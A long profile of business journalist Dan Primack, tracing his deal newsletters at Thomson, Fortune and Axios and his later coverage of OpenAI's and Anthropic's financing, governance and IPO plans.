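# Dan Primack's career in business journalism, from private equity newsletters to the financing of AI labs

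## Reporting private deals at Thomson, 2000 to 2010

Dan Primack is an American business journalist who covers venture capital, private equity and mergers. He writes Pro Rata, a weekday newsletter about deals, for the news company Axios. He previously created and wrote similar newsletters at Reuters and Fortune, according to Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism. His beat now includes AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He learned to cover deals during a decade at Thomson, the financial information company that became Thomson Reuters in 2008, mostly by writing about businesses that few people had heard of.

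### What a deal reporter covers

Venture capital is money invested in young private companies in exchange for a share of ownership. Private equity funds buy companies or large stakes in them, often with borrowed money, to sell later at a profit. A purchase that relies heavily on debt is called a leveraged buyout. Both kinds of fund raise most of their money from outside investors, known as limited partners, such as pension funds and university endowments. Both also need to cash out, usually through a sale to another company or an initial public offering (IPO), which is a company's first sale of shares to the public. People in the business use "private equity" loosely. In *Open for Business*, the 2006 post that launched his website, peHUB, Primack applied the term to anything that was neither publicly traded nor debt, from six-figure venture rounds to buyouts of $10 billion or more.

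A venture investment normally starts with a term sheet, a short document that sets out the amount invested, the company's valuation and the investors' rights. The valuation determines how much of the company the money buys. In November 2006 Primack listed a $15 million round for Topix.net, an online news company, at a valuation of $72 million before the new money. The company was therefore worth $87 million on paper after the investment, and the new shares came to about 17% of it.

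The Axios newsletter takes its name from the pro rata right, one of the rights an investor may ask for. Suppose an investor holds 10 of a company's 100 shares and the company issues 25 more. The investor's stake falls from 10% to 8%. A pro rata right lets the investor buy 10% of the new issue, or 2.5 shares, and so hold 12.5 of 125 shares, which is 10% again. The investor must pay the new price, which may be several times the old one if the company has done well. Whether early backers buy or let their stake shrink can hint at what insiders think of the company, but a fund that doesn't buy may simply have run out of money. In his listings, Primack routinely identified the "return backers" in a round.

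Companies have to disclose very little about private deals. A company with shares on a US exchange must publish its accounts and tell shareholders about major transactions. A private company can usually avoid this because Regulation D exempts private placements of securities from registration with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as Levin (2007), a lawyer at Kirkland & Ellis, explained. It instead files a Form D, officially titled "Notice of Exempt Offering of Securities" (SEC, *Form D*, 2010). The company gives its name and address, its directors and officers, the amount it is trying to raise and the amount it has sold so far on the form. It need not give a valuation or describe its product.

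Most companies volunteer little more. When the shopping start-up Spring announced its funding in 2014, 93 of the 151 words in its press release were a list of investors. Fortune (2014) reported that Spring issued the release because a Form D had already made the funding public. Buyers of whole companies can disclose just as little. In the last newsletter Primack wrote at Thomson, seven of the fifteen deals carry the line "No financial terms were disclosed".

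### An email with no budget

Primack had no training in any of this. He spent 1994–95 in Boston with City Year, a non-profit that places young people in community service. He later told his readers that his duties there included demolishing an abandoned crack house. He earned a degree in political science at Haverford College, and he co-founded and edited The 'Bury, a newspaper for teenagers and young adults in the Boston neighbourhood of Roxbury. In his final *peHUB Wire* (2010), he thanked Adam Reinebach for hiring him at a time when Primack probably could not have explained the difference between debt and equity. Because Primack had worked on a multi-millionaire's political campaign, Reinebach figured that big business people would not intimidate him.

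Primack covered private debt for a trade publication, Private Placement Letter, before moving in 2000 to Thomson Venture Economics, a data and publishing business that published the magazines Venture Capital Journal, Buyouts and Private Equity Week. When he gave an interview for The Wall Street Transcript's *Buyout Market Outlook* (2004), he was the company's editor-at-large and already better known for an email newsletter than for the magazines.

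That email was the PE Week Wire, which Primack started in 2002 with a development budget of $0 and, by his own account in peHUB's launch post, about 45 minutes of forethought. His group publisher found out a few days later. His aims seem to have been modest. According to *peHUB and peHUB Wire Will Continue After Primack Leaves* (2010), a post on Jon Greer's blog, he once wrote that he only wanted a little advertising money for a pet project.

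Primack recalled in 2010 that when a friend suggested taking a day off to ride roller coasters in September 2002, he said he couldn't leave until ten because his readers, then about 300, expected their email. The Wall Street Transcript reported over 13,000 readers in March 2004. PE Week Wire's *33,000 and Counting…* gave the next count in its headline on 3 October 2006. A month later, Thomson's announcement of peHUB, reproduced in Global Custodian's *Thomson Financial Creates Interactive Forum For The Private Equity Community*, put the number at 34,000. A headline in PE Week Wire (2007) gave 37,000 that May, and Primack gave 60,000 when he resigned in August 2010. These are Primack's and Thomson's own counts, and they switch between "readers" and "subscribers", so they show the trend more reliably than the exact size.

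The Wire was free, but Thomson used it to sell advertising and promote its paid magazines. Each time the mailing list grew by another thousand, Primack told readers that the magazines were worth paying for. In October 2006 he told them to whip out the corporate credit card. He pitched the advertising in much the same tone. An issue opened with a column, often jokey and sometimes containing a scoop, then listed the day's transactions in a fixed order of company, town, line of business, amount, lead investor and other investors. A venture capitalist could skip the column and still learn what competitors had done the day before.

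peHUB, the website, took longer to get going. In January 2006 the software investor Jeff Clavier published an open letter asking Primack for a real blog, with comments and permanent links. Primack had the same idea and spent more than a year getting eye-rolls for it inside Thomson, largely, he thought, because the word "blog" kept coming up. Then Matthew Burkley, head of strategy at Thomson Financial, agreed to pay for it over a 15-minute coffee. The site opened on 6 November 2006, and the trade press, including Dunnin (2006), in *Thomson Financial launches peHub private equity blogsite*, picked it up the next day. It was free to read, with guest bloggers from investment firms, a jobs section, an events calendar and a message board for MBA students. Searching the archive of deals back to mid-2000 cost $124 a year. The morning email carried on, as the start of a conversation that readers could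 continue on the site, and later took the name peHUB Wire.

The people Primack wrote about were also his readers, tipsters, guest contributors and, in some cases, advertisers. He also helped them recruit through an internship programme that, by his account, had placed over 450 summer interns by November 2009. Greer, who followed Primack's work from the public relations side, saw little sign that this closeness softened his coverage. Greer wrote that plenty of people in the industry had complaints about how Primack had portrayed them, or about his persistence in covering things they would have preferred to keep quiet.

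### Where the stories came from

Much of the work was reading regulatory filings. The issue that announced peHUB lists thirteen venture rounds, and Primack cites filings for five of them. It gives a valuation only for Topix.net, and he credits that figure to a rival publication, VentureWire.

Primack found some deals by reading regulatory filings. In November 2009 he published five funding rounds that had been disclosed only in Regulation D filings. One was a $15.5 million round for Siri, a San Jose company that was developing a web-based personal assistant and that Apple bought the following year. In August 2010, while looking through a day's Form Ds, he came across Trunk Show Inc., which seemed to have raised $1.15 million in a round led by New Atlantic Ventures. The company was not yet telling the public what it did, and its investor would not talk, but the name intrigued Primack and he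 dug further. He explained that a trunk show is a sale at which designers present new products directly to a select group of buyers, typically from department stores and boutiques. The company, he wrote, hoped to put that process online for the general public as well as for retailers.

He had the main point right. A 2015 Form D from Moda Operandi lists Trunk Show, Inc. as the company's former name. According to FashionNetwork's *Moda Operandi taps venture capital interest in fashion*, by 2011 it was running online designer trunk shows, where members could order clothes straight off the runway, and its first round had come from New Atlantic Ventures. The sum was tiny for his beat, but he had used a public document that any competitor could have opened to report on a start-up before it wanted publicity.

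Primack also used paperwork from other agencies. In the summer of 2010 he identified the buyer of PSC Industrials, a clean-up company owned by the investor Carl Icahn, from a filing at the Federal Trade Commission, which reviews mergers. He then got Icahn to tell him when the deal would close.

Filings rarely explain why a deal happened, so Primack needed sources who could. When Amazon agreed to buy the shoe retailer Zappos in July 2009, peHUB cited two unnamed sources who said that Michael Moritz of Sequoia Capital, a Zappos investor, had wanted to sell, while the chief executive, Tony Hsieh, had wanted to stay independent. Hsieh denied this in a statement, and other outlets believed him. Primack wrote with some relish that Hsieh admitted the truth nearly a year later. In Primack's experience, most subjects of an unwelcome story refuse to comment, confirm it with a favourable spin, or deny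 it, so Hsieh was unusual in denying it loudly and then admitting it much later.

Large buyouts called for a different sort of reporting, because the facts became public all at once. Around the start of April 2007, the buyout firm KKR agreed to acquire First Data, a credit card processor, for about $29 billion. The deal was about 25,000 times the size of Trunk Show's round, but it probably took Primack less work to report, because First Data was a listed company and had to tell its shareholders the price, $34 a share. Primack posted the news as it came in, attached the press release and told readers that the deal was the fifth-largest leveraged buyout in history, displacing that of the casino company Harrah's.

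Primack described his priorities in *Greetings, Salutations & Solicitations* (2010), written on his first day at Fortune. He wrote that he spent most of his day on original reporting and aimed to tell readers something they did not already know, though he sometimes failed and fell into "pure commentary".

### Second thoughts on Andreessen Horowitz

Some of that commentary proved wrong, and Primack later revisited it. In 2009 the internet entrepreneurs Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz set out to raise $250 million for a new venture firm. Primack reported the target and mocked it, using the word "bloated" and giving the pair very little chance of reaching it. He thought the sum was too large for a firm with two partners that planned first investments averaging around $500,000. Leaving aside fees and money reserved for later rounds, $250 million would pay for 500 investments of that size, far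 more than two people can manage. The firm, Andreessen Horowitz, went on to raise $300 million.

On 25 August 2010, the day before he left Thomson, he returned to the subject in peHUB (2010). He conceded that the firm had already invested most of the money, including a very large sum for a stake in Skype, and had added staff. He also acknowledged that both founders had gained influence, and now called the firm the hottest in venture capital "this side of Sequoia". He still thought his original argument made sense, "At least in theory".

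That was less evasive than it sounds. Primack had objected to a fund of that size making half-million-dollar investments, and the firm had put a large part of the money into Skype instead. His arithmetic still held, but the Skype investment made it largely irrelevant. His forecast that the fund would fall short was plainly wrong.

In the same column, Primack reported that several limited partners had told him Andreessen Horowitz was already raising a second fund, with a target of $650 million. He listed reasons for doubt: the target was more than twice the size of the first fund, the fundraising market had barely improved, and Andreessen sat on the boards of both HP and Facebook. Normally he would have bet against it, but this time he thought he might not. That November, the Los Angeles Times' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $650 million venture fund* (2010) reported that the firm had raised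 exactly $650 million in three weeks.

For two more years, Primack withheld judgement on how well the firm invested the money it had raised so easily. In July 2012 the software company VMware agreed to pay more than $1 billion for Nicira, one of the first fund's holdings. In *Nice-ira*, Primack (2012) reported that the fund had now returned its money twice over, and called this "an unassailable accomplishment". This was slightly premature, because his count included the sales of Nicira and Instagram, neither of which had closed. He also quoted his own 2009 mockery at length, because The New York Times had just suggested that he was protective of the firm.

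### Leaving Thomson

On 16 August 2010, Talking Biz News' *Fortune steals Primack away from Reuters* (2010) broke the news that Primack had given notice. peHUB would continue without him, and David Toll, the editor of Buyouts, would take over its morning email.

He published his last item for the site ten days later. He counted more than 3,000 posts and more than 2,000 daily emails, or close to one email for every working day since September 2002. Primack said the decision to leave was very difficult because of inertia and the thought of "going solo" rather than "marrying another corporate overlord". His readers would probably have followed him, but he took the job at Fortune because of a gut feeling, and he rated his gut as right 50.1% of the time.

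## Term Sheet at Fortune and Pro Rata at Axios

At Fortune, Primack worked for Daniel Roth, the editor of Fortune.com. Roth told colleagues by email that Primack would start as senior editor on 7 September 2010, according to Adweek's *Dan Primack to Join Fortune.com as Senior Editor*. Thomson kept peHUB Wire, so Primack had to build a second newsletter.

His new newsletter, Term Sheet, went out every weekday, and he also wrote for Fortune's website. Over six working days from 25 August to 2 September 2014, Primack published six issues of the newsletter and at least nine other stories, one of them with a colleague. In one story he named the private equity firm Blackstone as the "mystery backer" of the supermarket chain Market Basket, and in another he reported that the fantasy sports site FanDuel had raised venture capital. Fortune also made him a co-chair of its Brainstorm Tech conference,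 according to Adweek's *Matt Chaban Joins NY Times; Fortune and The Wire Make Changes*.

### A Monday issue of Term Sheet

Fortune's *Random Ramblings* (2015), the issue of 26 January, shows how Primack put the newsletter together. He began with a column, in this case about one venture firm's failed attempt to take over another. Below it, he warned that a blizzard was coming and that the timing of the next day's email might depend on his backup generator, or on whether he could ski cross-country to the nearest Dunkin' Donuts. He wrote that it might be late "but never canceled", and Fortune's archive does have an issue for that day.

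Next he picked one transaction as "The Big Deal". That day it was a $58 million round for TransferWise, a currency exchange start-up in London. TransferWise appeared at the top but still got just two sentences and a link to its website, like the other companies.

Five more venture rounds followed in descending order of size, from $40 million for a company that ran classified advertising sites in Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and Ghana to $1.2 million for a North Carolina service that delivered air filters to homes. Then came four private equity deals. Three were purchases of small businesses (in vehicle accessories, mobile X-rays and floor coverings), and none of those buyers disclosed a price. The only entry under "IPOs" was a forecast that nine companies, including Shake Shack, would price their shares that week.

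Under "Exits", Primack listed sales of companies that funds had backed, such as Harman International's $170 million purchase of Red Bend Software, an Israeli company. He added that Red Bend had raised around $25 million from venture firms, which he named. Readers could work out from this that the price was nearly seven times the money invested, although the venture firms' return must have been lower if founders and staff also held shares, as is usual.

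He then listed five "Other Deals", mostly between large listed companies, and four items about investment firms and their funds. Under the last heading, "Moving In, Up, On & Out", he reported five job changes, including the chief operating officer of a private equity firm leaving to run a children's charity.

The issue has 29 entries. Primack credited some to other outlets, such as The New York Times and the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. His own news was in the column at the top.

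### Kleiner Perkins and Social+Capital

Fortune also ran that Monday's column as a separate story on its website, with "Exclusive" in the headline. It reported that Kleiner Perkins, a venture firm more than 40 years old that had backed Google and Amazon early on, had tried to "acquire" Social+Capital Partnership and had recently given up. The former Facebook executive Chamath Palihapitiya had founded Social+Capital in 2011.

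In the deal Primack outlined, Palihapitiya and his partners Ted Maidenberg and Mamoon Hamid would have joined Kleiner's venture practice and become, in effect, its next generation of leaders. Kleiner needed new leaders because it had cleared out the previous group in late 2013. Primack noted that such takeovers sometimes happen in private equity but almost never in venture capital. It isn't obvious what the buyer would be paying for, since a venture firm has few assets apart from its people, who can leave, and its share of the profits on funds it has already raised.

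He attributed the story to "multiple sources" without describing them further, and neither firm would comment. He said he did not know how the newcomers would have fitted into Kleiner's structure, whether any of its five managers would have stepped down to make room, or how anyone would have valued Social+Capital and its two existing funds. He suggested that there were perhaps too many unanswered questions for one side or the other.

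Business Insider's *These Two Charts Explain Why Kleiner Perkins Wanted To Buy This Four-Year-Old* supported the story, citing its own sources, who confirmed that the talks had taken place and were off. John Doerr, Kleiner's best-known partner, told Bloomberg that the buzz about the talks was "overblown" and that the firm was talking to lots of people, but he did not deny that they had happened.

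Palihapitiya gave his side in May to another Fortune journalist, Rao (2015), in *Is Social+Capital's Chamath Palihapitiya the future of venture capital?*. He said Doerr had invited him for a walk in Palo Alto the previous December, days after Palihapitiya's father died, and had opened with "I want to talk about Kleiner 3.0." Palihapitiya was willing, but he wanted to run the fund jointly with Doerr and to control the firm's operations. Doerr took this to his partners, and Palihapitiya believed many of them balked. After trying for some days to rescue the deal, Doerr called to say the power-sharing plan would not go ahead.

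This agrees with Primack's account on the main facts and probably explains the failure better than he could in January. He had asked who at Kleiner would have to make way. According to Palihapitiya, the deal failed over that question, and the difficulty of valuing the firm hardly mattered. This is still one party's version, and Kleiner's spokeswoman declined to give Rao another.

Primack also predicted that Social+Capital would begin raising its third fund in the spring. The firm had raised $600 million and finished by 18 May. Palihapitiya told Rao that in December he had put off travelling for the fundraising, so the process had probably started well before Primack expected.

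### A message in the spam folder

In October 2016 Primack, who had spent sixteen years writing about people who invested in untested companies, announced that he was leaving to join a company that did not yet have a name. Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen, both from the political news site Politico, were starting it and had raised $10 million from investors including NBC News, according to Global Corporate Venturing's *Primack seeks new Fortune with VandeHei*. They planned a website for professionals and executives.

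Primack explained the decision to Kara Swisher of the technology site Recode, and *Primack leaving Fortune for new venture* (Roush, 2016) quoted her story at length. Allen's first message had gone to Primack's spam folder, and Primack credited Allen's persistence with getting him to join. After six years at Fortune, he wanted to get in on "the ground floor of something new". He had not fully settled what he would cover, except that it would fall somewhere between technology and business, and he thought the job might include events as well as writing.

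Primack wasn't tired of venture capital. He told Swisher that covering it was a bit like covering sports or politics, where the challenge is how to tell the story of what happened. Looking back, though, he was struck by how little the business had changed. He said venture capitalists fund other people's attempts to overturn the status quo, but their own industry "does not change very much", and very few people upend it.

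The remark has some truth to it. The headings in his newsletters barely changed either, and many of the same firms appeared under them year after year. But it is hard to reconcile with his reporting on the rapid rise of Andreessen Horowitz, and by April 2026 Primack had published a piece headlined "Venture capital is not what it was".

Like Thomson before it, Fortune planned to continue the newsletter after Primack left. The newsletter would still be called Term Sheet, so Primack needed a new name for his next one.

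### Pro Rata

The new company, Axios, launched its first newsletters on 9 January 2017 and planned to open its website on 18 January, according to *Axios launches newsletters, gearing up toward a full-fledged site just in time* (Wang, 2017). (One speaker biography in use in 2026 wrongly dates the launch to 2007.) VandeHei, the chief executive, told Wang that he was looking for people with deep knowledge of a subject and, ideally, a following because of it, and gave Allen, himself and Primack as examples. He thought it was easier to teach an expert to write the Axios way than to make a generalist care about a topic. Axios offered every employee shares in the company.

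Bulldog Reporter noted that Primack joined Axios as business editor. His newsletter, Pro Rata, was among those that appeared on the site's first day. In *Axios in early launch today; Dan Primack's newsletter returns with new name*, Paine picked out four items from it for readers in Philadelphia. Primack reported that the software company MuleSoft was preparing for an IPO and had reportedly hired Morgan Stanley. He listed the defence contractor Northrop Grumman's sale of BluVector, a cybersecurity business, to a Philadelphia private equity firm, and the sale of a video production company. He also told readers that NBC was an investor in Axios, which was already public but sensible for a deal reporter to mention about his own employer.

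Pro Rata was largely an old newsletter with a new name, as the title of Paine's post suggested. Primack made a similar point when Peter Kafka interviewed him for the podcast Recode Media, in an episode about the outlook for the economy in 2019. In an excerpt that Talking Biz News published, he said Pro Rata had a slightly different structure from most Axios newsletters and that the reason was "kind of just historical", since it was what he had always done.

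Kafka asked Primack how he balanced arcane detail that few readers would care about against telling everybody a little about everything. Primack said each issue had perhaps 30 or 40 news blurbs, depending on the day. He kept them very short and linked to fuller accounts elsewhere, because he was not going to analyse 40 deals in a day and nobody wanted to read that. He still aimed to tell readers something new, and he wanted them to arrive at work feeling smart and ready to do their jobs.

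Primack doesn't really balance the interests of specialists and general readers within any one item. A specialist in industrial equipment can find the day's one hydraulics deal and follow the link, and everyone else can skip it in a second or two. The column has to work for both. The resulting email is long for a company that sells brevity. VandeHei had promised Wang that each story on the Axios site would come with a summary the size of a phone screen. HackerNoon's *The Holy Grail of Email*, an analysis of Axios newsletters, put Primack's at over 1,800 words every weekday. Allen wrote more, around 3,000 words a day.

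### Eleven years apart

The headings in the 11 March 2026 edition of Pro Rata (Axios, 2026) are almost the same as those in Term Sheet in January 2015, and they appear in nearly the same order.

| Term Sheet, 26 January 2015 | Entries | Pro Rata, 11 March 2026 | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Big Deal | 1 | The BFD | 1 |
| Venture Capital Deals | 5 | Venture Capital Deals | 25 |
| Private Equity Deals | 4 | Private Equity Deals | 13 |
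| IPOs | 1 | Public Offerings | 2 |
| Exits | 4 | Liquidity Events | 4 |
| Other Deals | 5 | More M&A | 4 |
| Firms & Funds | 4 | Fundraising | 6 |
| Moving In, Up, On & Out | 5 | It's Personnel | 3 |
| Total | 29 | Total | 58 |

The total doubled, but two issues are too few to show a trend, and the mix of entries depends heavily on the day. On Monday 13 April 2026, Pro Rata had 37 entries, within the range Primack gave Kafka. Only three were venture rounds, while eleven concerned public offerings.

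The increase in the size of the rounds is more striking. TransferWise's $58 million was the biggest venture round in the 2015 issue, and would have come ninth in the March 2026 list. Nexthop AI, a networking company, came first with $500 million at a valuation of $4.2 billion, including the new money, so everyone who invested in the round got about 12% of the company in total. Primack gave no valuations for the six venture rounds in 2015, and gave them for only three of the 25 in March 2026.

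Each entry still follows the order he used at Thomson, though he now sometimes calls the existing backers "insiders". Small pictures mark some industries, with an ambulance for health care, a lightning bolt for energy and a rocket for space companies, so readers who follow only one of these can scan the margin for it. HackerNoon attributed the ambulance's place among the ten most common bold phrases in Axios newsletters mostly to Primack.

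The writing at the top has changed more. In 2015 Primack told the Kleiner story in ordinary paragraphs, but at Axios he uses bullet points and stock labels such as "Catch up quick" and "What they're saying". On 11 March his column had not come together in time, so he published short items from his notebook instead. The first was about private equity investors who were still grumbling that New Mountain Capital, a buyout firm, had called off the sale of five health-care companies and so denied them around $10 billion. Primack added that the price had risen from $30 billion to $32 billion in the final weeks, that the buyer had planned to use more debt than expected, and that feelings on both sides seemed frayed. Like the Kleiner story, the item is about a failed deal and two parties who disagree about why it failed, but it is much shorter.

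"The BFD" is "The Big Deal" with an expletive added. It runs to several paragraphs, compared with two sentences for TransferWise in "The Big Deal". The size of a deal has little to do with whether Primack features it. In one issue he picked the sale of Lionel, a 126-year-old maker of model trains, because he was a sucker for nostalgia and thought it had been the most important brand of his father's childhood. Under "What they're saying", he quoted his father, Bill Primack, on why Lionel trains were better value than American Flyer.

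Primack doesn't write all of *Axios Pro Rata* himself. His boss wrote the opening column on 13 April (VandeHei, 2026), and Primack said in his introduction that this made his morning easier.

### The podcast, and other versions of the newsletter

The first episode of the Pro Rata podcast, Axios' *The Incredible Shrinking Tech-lash* (2018), appeared on 23 July 2018, according to its feed listing and show notes. It ran for 12 minutes and 3 seconds. Primack and his guest, Allen, discussed President Trump's quarrels with Amazon and The Washington Post. Primack also talked about space rubbish collector as a possible future job.

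The podcast shared the newsletter's name but covered little of the same subject matter. In the first week, Primack talked to Kim Hart, an Axios managing editor, about whether 5G networks would widen the gap between cities and rural areas, and to the media reporter Sara Fischer about the future of print, according to Axios (2018). The podcast also discussed former Uber employees who were founding start-ups, a topic closer to the newsletter's. Around the end of the month, Axios (2018) listed episodes on 3D-printed guns and election hacking. Primack covered other stories, such as the shrinking of General Electric, in a segment called "Final Two". Most of these early guests were Axios colleagues.

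In June 2020 Axios turned the podcast into an afternoon show, Axios Re:Cap. MediaPost's *'Axios' To Launch Daily Podcast Covering Politics, Economics* reported that the relaunch had happened "this week" and that a new morning programme, Axios Today, would follow the next Monday. Pushkin Industries, which co-produced Axios Today, gave that Monday as 22 June, so Re:Cap began in the week of 15 June. The podcast's 2018 debut is now listed as episode 1 in the Re:Cap feed. In April 2021 Axios advertised Re:Cap as a ten-minute show on the biggest business story of the day, hosted by Primack on weekdays at 4:30 pm Eastern time. By then the guests included business leaders and political operators as well as reporters, according to Axios. Primack's Axios biography in April 2026 describes him as a business editor and the author of Pro Rata, and does not mention a podcast.

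He also had a part in Axios's television series, though it is hard to say how large. According to Streamline's *Axios*, the series began on HBO on 4 November 2018 with an interview of Trump by VandeHei and the reporter Jonathan Swan. HBO's cast page lists Primack as himself. Axios also holds conferences named after the BFD. In November 2025, it called them "the live versions of this newsletter" (Axios, 2025).

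Pro Rata itself stayed free. In January 2017, VandeHei had told Wang that Axios would add an expensive subscription service later that year. Axios Pro launched in January 2022, with daily newsletters on deals in financial technology, health technology and retail at $599 a year each. Turvill and Kersley (2022) wrote in *Axios launches $599-a-year Pro newsletters* that the success of Pro Rata, which then had around 200,000 subscribers, had partly inspired Axios Pro, but they did not credit Primack with creating the new service. George Moriarty, who came from the trade publication InvestmentNews, and Michael Flaherty led the editorial team of Axios Pro, which had 16 staff.

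The two have since become more closely linked. Moriarty told Turvill and Kersley that he wanted no silos between the free and paid sides, and expected some of the paid team's scoops to appear outside the paywall. In the issue of 11 March 2026, Primack credits Axios Pro for two items, one of them an $81 million round for Chowbus, which makes software for Asian restaurants. Moriarty was an editor of the 14 July issue of Pro Rata (Axios, 2026). By September, Axios Pro's section of the site had its own deal list, Axios' *Pro Rata Premium First Look* (2026), with the familiar "Fundraising" and "It's Personnel" headings. Axios was now selling an extended version of Primack's free email, which Thomson had used to sell magazines.

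## How deal reporting led to OpenAI and Anthropic

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors said he had been "not consistently candid" with them. The news seems to have surprised Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had committed $10 billion but had no representative among the six directors.

OpenAI had chosen this structure deliberately, as Axios' *What to know about OpenAI after CEO Sam Altman's bombshell firing* explained that weekend. It began as a nonprofit research organisation that aimed to ensure artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people at most kinds of work) would benefit all of humanity. The field then turned to models trained on vast amounts of text and images, which worked well but were expensive. Because a nonprofit can't sell shares to raise money,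 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take outside investment, with a cap on investors' profits. The nonprofit's board still controlled the subsidiary and could fire its chief executive. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, held two of the six board seats, so the other four directors could outvote them.

Axios credited Primack and a colleague, Scott Rosenberg, as contributors to that article. In a comment under his name, Primack wrote that the structure was "not a typical playbook" but had helped cover the massive computing costs of running ChatGPT.

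This deal reporter's reading is right about the money but omits the control investors gave up to get in. The subsidiary was a fairly ordinary way to raise capital, but the board above it was unusual because it owed investors nothing. In a normal venture deal, a backer of Microsoft's size would have asked for a board seat or a veto over large decisions. Microsoft had neither, and Altman got his job back within days largely because staff and investors put pressure on the board.

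In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit, according to Axios' *OpenAI reorg sets up $500 billion for-profit AI behemoth*. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake worth around $130 billion, and Microsoft received 27%.

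### Where the venture capital went

Primack could cover all this with little change to his beat. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for more than 60% of the venture capital committed to US start-ups, according to PitchBook figures in Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). A newsletter that listed venture deals daily had to include them. By October, OpenAI was reportedly raising another $30 billion privately, about 500 times the size of the TransferWise round that Term Sheet led with in January 2015.

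The funds' own investors also stood to gain or lose a lot from the two companies. Venture firms had paid out little cash for years, and they were now promising their limited partners large returns from the coming IPOs. Axios described the pitch as "access" rather than "picking", meaning that everyone already knew which companies to buy and a good fund was one that could get into the round. The risk was that US technology companies' sudden enthusiasm for models anyone can download could take business from the labs the funds had paid so much to invest in.

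When Primack covers a deal, he usually asks who is investing, on what terms, and who ends up in control. Control matters mostly to the owners when a company makes air filters or train sets, but at a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models, control also determines who can hold back a dangerous model or dismiss the person who wants to release it. Who holds those powers is a large part of what people mean by AI governance.

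The two subjects had plainly merged by 2 June 2026, the day after Anthropic gave the SEC a confidential draft of its IPO paperwork. That day's edition of Axios's Pro Rata newsletter listed five things to watch. Some were standard business questions, such as whether corporate customers would cut their AI spending. Another was Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, committed to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Pro Rata considered this more significant than OpenAI's foundation and warned that it might lead some investors to discount the stock.

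The newsletter also suggested that Anthropic could list in mid-August if it moved as fast as SpaceX had, but Anthropic took until November. It said OpenAI would probably have published its own prospectus by the time Anthropic set a price, but OpenAI put off its offering to 2027.

### The case for staying out

Primack has also covered AI beyond the labs' own fundraising. *Apple could win the AI race without running* (Axios, 14 April 2026) examines a company that had mostly stayed out of the race. Apple was not buying huge numbers of chips to train models and, unlike Microsoft and Amazon, was not investing large sums in OpenAI or Anthropic.

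Apple might profit anyway. If people need good hardware to use AI, they may replace their phones sooner, and Apple's reputation for privacy may help it sell them new ones. Apple also takes a cut of what users pay through its App Store, so it can make money from the labs whichever one wins.

Primack attributed this argument to investors, writing that more and more of them had been "whispering about" it, including some venture capitalists with big AI holdings. He named none of them, so readers can't tell how many there were. Still, people who own large stakes in AI labs have good reason to keep such a thought to themselves, so it is somewhat more interesting that they shared it with a reporter.

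Primack raised the objections himself. Apple needed a better Siri, and if it used Google's models for that, the computing capacity would have to come from somewhere. OpenAI was working on its own device with Jony Ive, Apple's former star designer, which could hurt the iPhone or even end the dominance of apps. People might also use AI mainly through software agents running on some other machine. Primack thought Apple would probably benefit from that too, and quoted his colleague Ina Fried, who had noted that the Mac mini was sold out because enthusiasts were using it to run agents.

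The June issue of Pro Rata supplies another objection, which he left out. Anthropic owed its lead largely to business customers. A bank that buys AI for its staff does not normally pay through the App Store, so Apple's "tax" would not apply to much of the revenue.

### Six arguments about an IPO

Primack wrote most directly about AI safety in an article that followed the weekend of 12 September 2026. An Anthropic employee had just resigned with a dire public warning about AI. That Saturday, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay arguing that the labs needed to pace their development of new models. Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Altman, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all broadly agreed, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) in Axios.

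Altman had gone further in an interview released the same day, calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). He said OpenAI had a great deal of safety work to do and that he was happy to do it as a private company. Some people on social media thought Anthropic should wait too.

On Monday morning, Primack (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* that "multiple sources" had told Axios Anthropic was still likely to go public that year. In the rest of the article, he briefly lists reasons, some his own and some borrowed, and does not always say which are which.

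Primack claimed that business and demand had not changed. Anthropic had promised to let outsiders evaluate its models and had suggested a pace that might delay new ones, but its main rival had done the same, and no company loses ground if all of them slow down together. He added that there was "an insane amount of untapped revenue" in models already on sale.

His evidence about investors was weaker than it looked. He wrote that their fear of missing out was no different from the week before, and linked to *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026). Axios had published that article on 10 September, two days before Amodei's essay, so it could show that investors had dismissed earlier warnings from outside the companies' management, but not how they would react to four lab leaders calling for a slowdown.

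Primack wrote that Anthropic "might" see the weekend as strengthening the case for an IPO, on the grounds that a public company is more transparent and therefore safer. He did not make this argument himself or report that Anthropic had made it. Altman holds the directly opposite position, and Primack doesn't choose between the two in the article.

The argument has some merit, since Anthropic would have to disclose far more once listed, including the risks to its business. But disclosure rules exist to protect investors, so they would reveal a lawsuit or a large debt more reliably than a worrying safety test result, unless that result also threatened the share price. Quarterly results also give managers a reason to ship products on time, which is presumably part of what Altman had in mind.

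Primack pointed out, again in his own voice, that investors could already buy shares in the owners of two other frontier labs: Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Neither stock had stopped trading because of the uproar. The comparison is weaker than he suggested, because Alphabet also sells search advertising and SpaceX also launches rockets. A law restricting advanced models would affect only part of their business, whereas Anthropic has little else to sell.

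**Slowing down might save money.** He called this one "a cynical argument" and did not say who made it. Training new models takes an enormous amount of computing, so a slower schedule could cut Anthropic's costs and make its finances more attractive just before a share sale.

He paired it with the charge of regulatory capture, meaning that a company is shaping the rules to hold back its competitors. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, had made that charge on Saturday night, when he dared the labs to slow down without waiting for the government. Primack reported the accusation without endorsing it, then added that anyone who believes it will "probably also buy Anthropic stock". The joke is also sound reasoning, since a company that writes its own rules ought to be profitable to own.

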